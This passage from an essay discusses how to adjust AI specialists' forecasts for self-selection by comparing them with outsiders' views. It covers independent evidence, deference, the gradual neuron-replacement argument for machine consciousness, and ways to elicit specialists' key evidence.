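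Vavova's principle about independent reasons requires that this evidence not depend on the reader's opinion of the conclusion. Surveys of students before they entered climate science would qualify, but a feeling that climate scientists are alarmists would not. It also helps to settle on s before seeing which way it moves the answer, and to apply the same standard to experts whose views the reader welcomes. For example, a reader who discounts digital minds researchers because believers choose that field should be just as ready to discount a society of AI sceptics.

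Outsiders may also know too little for their opinions to be useful. The formula reduces this problem by using their opinions only as a starting point, then adding the part of the gap between outsiders and specialists that comes from learning. Outsiders therefore don't need to have read the literature, as long as they understand the question and believe their answer. A member of the public who says 50% because she has no idea doesn't meet that condition, and moving a specialist's 5% towards her 50% would make the forecast worse.

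One remedy is to let the outsiders study the subject for a few days before they answer. But s then has to be higher, because learning can explain less of the remaining gap. If the outsiders learned everything the specialists know and still disagreed, s would be 1. By that reasoning, the persuasion tournament's superforecasters deserve a high weight on the risk of extinction, since they had spent months with the specialists' arguments and barely changed their forecasts. How high the weight should be depends on whether they considered those arguments fairly.

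Deference causes a similar problem. Outsiders often look up what experts think, and one of Caviola and Saad's participants cited the survey of AI researchers as a source for their own forecast dates. When outsiders have moved their estimates towards those of the specialists, the gap between the groups is smaller than it would be if they had judged independently, so the formula corrects too little.

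Finally, some readers would do better to judge the arguments themselves, since an argument's strength doesn't depend on who finds it convincing. Caviola and Saad's participants mention one argument for conscious machines in which a person's brain cells are replaced one at a time with artificial parts that do exactly the same job. If experience depended on biology, it would have to fade or vanish at some point while the person went on thinking and talking as before, which seems implausible. A sceptic can reply that our sense of what is implausible may be a poor guide in such an unfamiliar case.

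Judging the arguments directly is often better than adjusting medians when a reader can follow them, but it doesn't entirely escape self-selection. Specialists wrote most of the arguments she will read, and people who thought the subject was foolish mostly didn't write theirs down. For most questions about AI, she will also have to take some technical claims on trust, so she will still have to decide whom to believe.

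Weighing specialists against outsiders can still help locate useful evidence. AI Impacts notes that if AGI researchers' earlier dates are not due to bias, these researchers probably have information that other AI researchers lack, and it would be worth finding out what it is. The same applies to digital minds researchers. Someone could ask them which evidence moved them most, then show it to AI researchers who had never considered the subject. Measuring how much those researchers changed their views would provide more information about s than another survey of either group.
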